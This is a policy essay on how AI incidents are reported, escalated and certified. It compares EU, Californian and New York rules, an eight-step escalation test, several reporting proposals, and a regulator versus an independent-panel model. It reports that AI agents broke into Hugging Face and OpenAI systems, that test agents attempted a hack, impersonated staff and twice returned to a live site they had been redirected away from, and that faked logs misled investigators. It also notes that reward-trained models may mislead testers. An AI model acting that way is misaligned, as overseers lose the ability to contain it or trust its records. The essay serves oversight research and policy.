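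Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for failing to report an incident.

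So far the Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic and is "currently assessing" their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act's research exemption may prevent them. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, in which case the Commission might not have to decide whether a "serious incident" had occurred.

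OpenAI also paused some of its own work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Internet access alone would not meet California's threshold, so the company acted on a much weaker signal than the law requires. A voluntary pause can also start without the months or years a lawsuit takes. But OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and a company under more commercial pressure might not have paused.

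### When hiding an incident is cheaper

Bonta's lawsuit could discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. Suppose a company that reports an incident has a 20% chance of facing a $100 million court judgment, for an expected cost of $20 million. Suppose also that if it hides the incident, it has a 10% chance of being exposed and having to pay the judgment plus California's $1 million fine. The expected cost of hiding the incident is then only $10.1 million.

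In this example, the fine for hiding an incident would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting cheaper. The EU's maximum fine exceeds that for any company with annual sales above about $3.3 billion. It also applies to companies that withhold information the Commission has requested or give misleading answers. A large fine for concealment increases the incentive to report, but a large penalty for the incident itself can reduce it if the incident is unlikely to be exposed.

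### What the people harmed receive

A famine declaration is meant to bring help to the people harmed, and it seldom punishes whoever caused their hunger. The measures available after an AI incident mostly punish whoever caused the harm and do little to help the people harmed.

| Measure | Who decides on it | What the people harmed receive |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | The developer, at first | Nothing directly; they may not learn of the report |
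| Inquiry | A regulator or attorney general | Possibly evidence for their own claims, if the findings become public |
| Fine | The Commission, or a court in California | Usually nothing, because the money goes to public budgets |
| Market restriction | The Commission | Protection from further harm by the same model, but no repair of past harm |
| Voluntary pause | The developer | Less risk of further harm while it lasts |
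| Court order | A judge | Changes in the company's conduct, and sometimes money |

Lawsuits offer the clearest route to compensation. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June 2026, seeking damages as well as penalties, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged people to harm themselves. Even if the states win money, individual users may not receive it. Bonta says in his complaint that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments, but the complaint's title does not list damages among the relief sought.

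People can claim compensation only if they know that an AI system may have harmed them. In the hospital example, a regulator could investigate and fine the developer without any of the patients hearing about it. A patient still ill at home would need someone to tell her that the software had made a mistake, so that she could go back to a doctor.

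## Proposals for certifying AI harm

AI has no counterpart to the Famine Review Committee. Companies still decide how, when and what to report after their models break out of a test, as Fischer and Presta observe. Several proposals published since 2025 would change part of this. They differ mainly in who may start a case, who decides it and on what evidence, and who can appeal.

### An eight-step test for international alarms

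*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, a test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It draws on rules for epidemics, nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and banking, and narrows 27 possible criteria to eight. An assessor applies them in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" brings in other countries, "alert" sends them information or offers help, and "discard" means no international action.

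1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help cause the incident? The assessor also records how sure the answer is. If the evidence is weak, the case stays open while someone looks for more.
2. **Scope.** Does the case belong to an excluded field, such as defence? Gomez and colleagues exclude none.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system? A single yes means escalate.
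4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? If so, the assessor judges them together. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Severity.** Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries? Is it still spreading across a border, and either irreversible or impossible to contain without another country's help? Either means escalate. Other harm still spreading across borders leads to an alert.
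7. **Permanence.** Has a contained incident done irreversible damage that affects other countries? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Could the incident easily have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same fault affect other developers or countries? If so, alert. Otherwise, discard.

The immediate triggers apply even if nobody has yet come to harm. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the developer who first sees such a danger usually cannot see what happens next. A company may discover that its model helped someone design a weapon without ever learning whether that person built it. The World Health Organization has a similar rule for a few diseases, such as smallpox, which countries must report however mild the case.

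If assessors do not know how much of the harm is permanent, they start from the worst estimate consistent with the first reports and revise it later. This makes false alarms more likely, which is reasonable when a missed case would do much more damage than a false alarm.

### Results on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
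|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | They targeted critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Many small cases formed a pattern that crossed borders |
| A platform for AI agents, Moltbook, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss; the company secured it within hours |
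| People had mental health crises during chatbot conversations | Escalate | Some died, and the chatbots operate worldwide |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Little harm so far, but similar agents could do more |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
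| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI had flagged the danger, not caused it |
| Russian military intelligence spread fake news made with AI | Escalate | The linked cases did severe harm together |
| A Russian network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |

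The exercise produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards, but their accuracy can't be measured because no one had an independent list of correct answers. The exercise was more useful for finding faults. The military case would have been the gravest of the ten, but the researchers discarded it under a defence exclusion, although their second step excludes nothing. They also discarded the ricin plot, although the first step is supposed to keep a case open when the evidence about AI is weak. They raise the idea of a "hold for investigation" status, which would resemble the IPC's "unclassified".

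The paper gives two accounts of the Grok case. In one, the images crossed the severity threshold when assessors added them together. In the other, the images reached only level 3 for each kind of harm, and the case escalated because it had crossed borders. The scale does not combine different kinds of harm or give extra weight to harm to children, though some of the images showed children. Since the test's designers explain the same outcome in two incompatible ways, regulators working against a deadline will probably disagree about outcomes too.

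The criteria have a different fault when applied to chatbot-related mental health crises, which have no clear beginning or end. Once assessors have found such harm in two countries, it meets the sixth criterion every week, so the alarm either never stops or people learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm only when losses exceed an agreed level. For example, if the share of ChatGPT users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, that would be about 90,000 more people a week among 900 million users. But the normal level has to be agreed first, or each developer will choose its own.

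The Hugging Face attack happened after the paper came out, and the test's result for it depends on when the test is applied. While the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, the third step would have required escalation, because OpenAI had not connected the attack to its own testing and so could not have confirmed that it was able to stop them. But OpenAI was the company that had to answer this question, and it did not know that the question concerned its own models. By 21 July, when OpenAI came forward, the attack was over and might have led only to an alert.

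Gomez and colleagues do not specify who would apply the test. They expect developers and public databases to supply most cases, but point out that the developers who see hazards first have the least incentive to report them. The test includes no way to appeal a result, or to reopen a pattern after the time limit even if new evidence connects old incidents.

### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, mostly to get more cases and better evidence to investigators. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would settle the dispute over whether EU law exempts research, for future cases. The law would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent to whoever runs it. With such tracing, Hugging Face might have known within hours whose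 agents had broken in.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses. Companies would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs were made and share the lessons with the industry. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would test "safe harbor" arrangements, which shield a company from some of the consequences of what it discloses. Independent investigation is the biggest change, but a developer could still argue that its case was not serious enough to need one, and none of the seven recommendations provides an appeal.

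The Carnegie Endowment's report on California, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an approach that relies more on the companies. The report starts from an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too soon or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. California's answer is to let companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) first outlined this approach.

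Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that developers and the public can both report incidents to the state, but a member of the public cannot make the state review a report. If the state seeks a fine, the developer can defend itself in court. The Carnegie report says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and that its early choices about how to sort this information will matter for years. The approach resolves the evidence dilemma only if the state receives that information.

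Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, want to extend reporting beyond the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. But by early 2026 hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation, and half of the agents people downloaded were meant for unrestricted environments. They would instead base coverage on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They would have everyone in the supply chain report, not just the developer. They also call for common reporting standards, cheaper ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

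They wrote their memo for New York, which may be able to act on some of it without a new law. The state's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The public will be able to report incidents to the office, but only the attorney general can enforce the RAISE Act. It gives victims no right to sue, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains.

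Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its goal is learning or accountability;
- who sends reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security;
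- how close to actual harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether reporters stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

Wei and Heim warn that a single system can rarely serve both goals, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. American aviation therefore sends voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. GovAI's safe harbor could also attract few developers if they see little to gain from it.

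Wei and Heim would also take reports from users, employees, victims and outside experts. In a European survey, people with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time, so a regulator that waits for complaints to reach it would miss most of them. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting reports of AI incidents from the public.

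Britain's proposal could cover the most countries but has the least detail. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) proposes that the compact cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have yet to negotiate who could start or decide a case. A compact could give investigators access across borders, which no American state can do alone. But if it let each government judge its own companies, it would share the main weakness of the nuclear accident scale.

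| Proposal | Who may start a case | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | In practice, developers and incident databases | Left open | First reports, read cautiously | None |
| GovAI | Developers, through wider compulsory reporting | Independent investigators would examine serious cases | Data that developers must preserve | Not among the recommendations |
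| *Trust but Verify*, on California | Developers and the public | The state, which must review only developers' reports | Companies' disclosures, checked by public bodies | Developers can contest a fine in court |
| Matias and Zhang, on New York | Anyone in the supply chain | The state's AI office; the attorney general enforces the law | Reports that follow common standards | Victims cannot sue under the Act |
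| Wei and Heim | Companies, employees, users, victims and outside experts | A regulator for accountability; another body for learning | Reports, then investigation | Not among the seven choices |
| Manchester Compact | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated |

Appeals are the least developed part of these proposals. A developer can usually challenge a fine in court, but a patient or benefit claimant has no obvious way to challenge a finding that nothing serious happened.

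### The argument for an independent certifier

The argument for giving AI something like the Famine Review Committee has four premises:

1. People who would bear the cost of a finding should not make it.
2. Independent experts can get the evidence they need.
3. A graded scale can cover different kinds of harm.
4. What has worked for famine can work for AI.

If all four are true, an independent panel should judge the seriousness of AI incidents more reliably than a developer can.

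### Conflicts of interest and expertise

Carmakers provide some of the best evidence for the first premise. Wei and Heim report that when the American road safety regulator asked manufacturers about possible defects, they denied that there were any and gave confusing answers. One later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified. Companies also exploited state data breach laws that did not require them to report the theft of encrypted data, and some stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key.

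Independent experts may be less biased than a developer, but they also know less about its systems. *Trust but Verify* relies on companies partly because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model. Air accident investigators have a similar problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets outside experts and interested parties, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, take part in its investigations. It has no power to regulate, which helps it get their cooperation, but it reaches its own conclusions. An AI panel could likewise use a developer's engineers to establish what happened without letting them rate the harm.

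A panel may not be needed at all. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a test in October 2026 in which a small company, Trajectory Labs, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they attempted a hack and impersonated staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice found their way back to the real one. Both organisations published accounts of the incident, though no law required them to. Neely thinks they were so open because each knew that the other would publish.

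That works when the injured party can detect an attack and has an audience. Most of the people whom Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly billed had neither. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with, but people in that position are the least able to create one themselves.

### Access and secrecy

The second premise is not yet true for AI, because outsiders see a developer's logs only if the company lets them. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a full account of an attack may help someone repeat it. California's law allows for this by requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass reports on, even to other parts of government, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

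Developers accept some information sharing. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors". An outside panel certifying harm would want to be among those notified.

Investigators should keep what they read confidential, but the need for secrecy does not justify keeping them out. The American government already stations examiners inside large banks and nuclear plants to oversee them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would station them inside AI companies too. These examiners would see evidence that companies might leave out of a report, but they may become reluctant to criticise staff they work beside every day.

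Matias and Zhang note that models that learn by trial and reward can have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Investigators with full access could therefore still be misled, as the faked logs in the OpenAI case showed, so a panel would also need evidence from the victim's side. Wei and Heim add that companies afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records. The second premise therefore depends on laws that give investigators access and specify what records companies must keep.

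### Different harms on one scale

The scale that Gomez and colleagues used grades each kind of harm separately, so it can cover a death, a stolen database and a false debt, which have no common unit. Level 4 means that a harm needs an international response, so an assessor can assign it to both a privacy breach and an injury without claiming that they are equally bad. Emergency departments do something similar when they give a heart attack and a severe burn the same priority.

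This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide how large a privacy breach deserves the same response as a serious injury. Gomez and colleagues admit that such decisions are value judgements and that harms which are easy to count fit a numerical scale better. Their own test worked least well for psychological harm, for which they found no agreed markers of severity. Experts also have not settled which AI risks are unacceptable. The Future Society (2026) reports that closed-door talks at its meeting in Athens aimed, in part, to build a shared understanding of those risks.

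*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. American agencies would publish the scale within six months and test it against real incidents. The scale would grade how dangerous a model is, so it could help decide which models need the strictest safeguards. It would not help a panel judge a benefits system that bills people for debts they do not owe, using a harmless model or no model at all.

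A panel could start with the harms that already have usable measures, such as deaths, injuries, false accusations and unauthorised access to computer systems. It would have to say openly that it could not yet grade the rest, because people might otherwise assume that anything ungraded was harmless.

### Speed and money

An AI-driven worm could spread around the world in the two to three weeks that a famine review takes, so a panel that waits for good evidence cannot also raise the first alarm. The fourth premise holds only if someone else raises that alarm, using simple triggers like those in the third step of the escalation test. The panel could rate the incident's severity later, as nuclear regulators rate an accident after the evacuation.

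Famine monitoring also shows the risk of relying on a single funder. If one government paid for an AI panel, that government might protect its own companies. If developers paid, they could threaten to stop after an unwelcome finding. Neely points to insurers, who funded safety checks on ships and electrical devices long before governments regulated them. Insurers lose money when accidents happen, so they have reason to want accurate records, but they may also resist a finding that obliges them to pay a claim. A compulsory levy on developers, fixed by law for several years, would make it harder for any one payer to withdraw funding.

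Influence can come from job moves as well as money. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of the eighteen people who wrote or advised on it had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the Californian office that receives incident reports. This shows how few specialists there are and how easily they move between companies and public bodies, though it doesn't make the report wrong. A panel could bar its members from working for developers for two years after they leave, but some of the best candidates would then refuse to serve.

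The premises support a certifier with a limited job. It could judge how serious an incident was if the law gave it secure funding and access to records, and if it admitted which harms it could not grade. Someone else, who could act within hours, would have to give the first warning.

### Two arrangements compared: the author's analysis

The comparison below is the author's own analysis, not a finding of any of the sources.

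In the first arrangement, the **regulator model**, a developer must report a possible serious incident or near miss to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. The regulator can demand records and decides how serious the event was. The developer can appeal to a court.

In the **panel model**, independent specialists take petitions from a list of outsiders, including companies under attack, ombudsmen, trade unions, patients' groups and legal aid offices. The panel has a right to records and publishes its reasons. It can find that a threshold was crossed, was probably crossed or was not crossed, or that nobody can tell. It cannot impose fines. Either side may ask for one review by different specialists.

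Both models cover all automated decisions, including those that don't use machine learning. An organisation that builds a system for its own use counts as the developer.

**The Hugging Face attack.** Under the 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 24 July 2026 at the latest. If the irregular activity it detected in May counted as a near miss, a report then could have brought in the regulator weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. Only the developer could have given such an early warning, and only it could have reported some of the damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the agents compromised parts of the company's own research systems, damage that Hugging Face could not have seen.

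Under the panel model, Hugging Face could have petitioned on 16 July, when it disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. The panel could have asked every large developer to search its logs, which might have identified OpenAI a few days earlier. If the panel had needed three weeks, as a famine review does, its finding would have come around 6 August. That would have been too late to help contain the attack, but in time to establish what OpenAI knew in May, which the invited investigators could not examine.

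In the Robodebt case, the Australian government was both the developer and the organisation accused of causing harm. It continued the scheme despite its own lawyers' doubts and the tribunal ruling of March 2017, so it would probably not have reported itself. The regulator could have opened a case only by acting on complaints or press reports.

A legal aid office could have petitioned the panel soon after the tribunal's ruling. Anyone with a claimant's payslips could check the calculation, and a random sample of 400 debts would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. If the office had petitioned in April 2017 and the panel had taken six months, it would have issued its finding in October 2017, 25 months before the government conceded in November 2019.

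That estimate is optimistic about the panel, because the government could have rejected the finding or taken longer to hand over records. The panel also would not have helped the first people who received false debts, before any outside organisation had noticed the pattern.

| | Regulator model | Panel model |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: earliest start | May 2026, if near misses count; otherwise by 24 July | 16 July 2026 |
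| Hugging Face: main weakness | Depends on OpenAI recognising the attack as its own | Too slow to help contain the attack |
| Robodebt: earliest likely start | Perhaps never, unless the regulator acts on outside complaints | Soon after the ruling of March 2017 |
| Robodebt: main weakness | The agency judges its own conduct first | The government can ignore the finding |

The regulator model works better when the developer has the evidence and is willing to report it, while the panel model works better when the people harmed have evidence that the developer would rather ignore. Suppose developers report 60% of serious cases and outsiders bring 40% to a panel. If the two groups miss cases independently, a country with both models would learn of 76%, because both groups would miss 24% (0.4 × 0.6). The share would be higher if outsiders were especially good at finding the cases that developers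 miss, as Robodebt suggests they might be.

Using both a regulator and a panel costs more, and the two may disagree. The law could let the regulator order urgent measures, such as a pause or the preservation of logs, and leave the final severity rating to the panel. If the regulator departed from that rating, it would have to publish its reasons. The people harmed could then challenge those reasons in court, even if the developer was satisfied with the decision.
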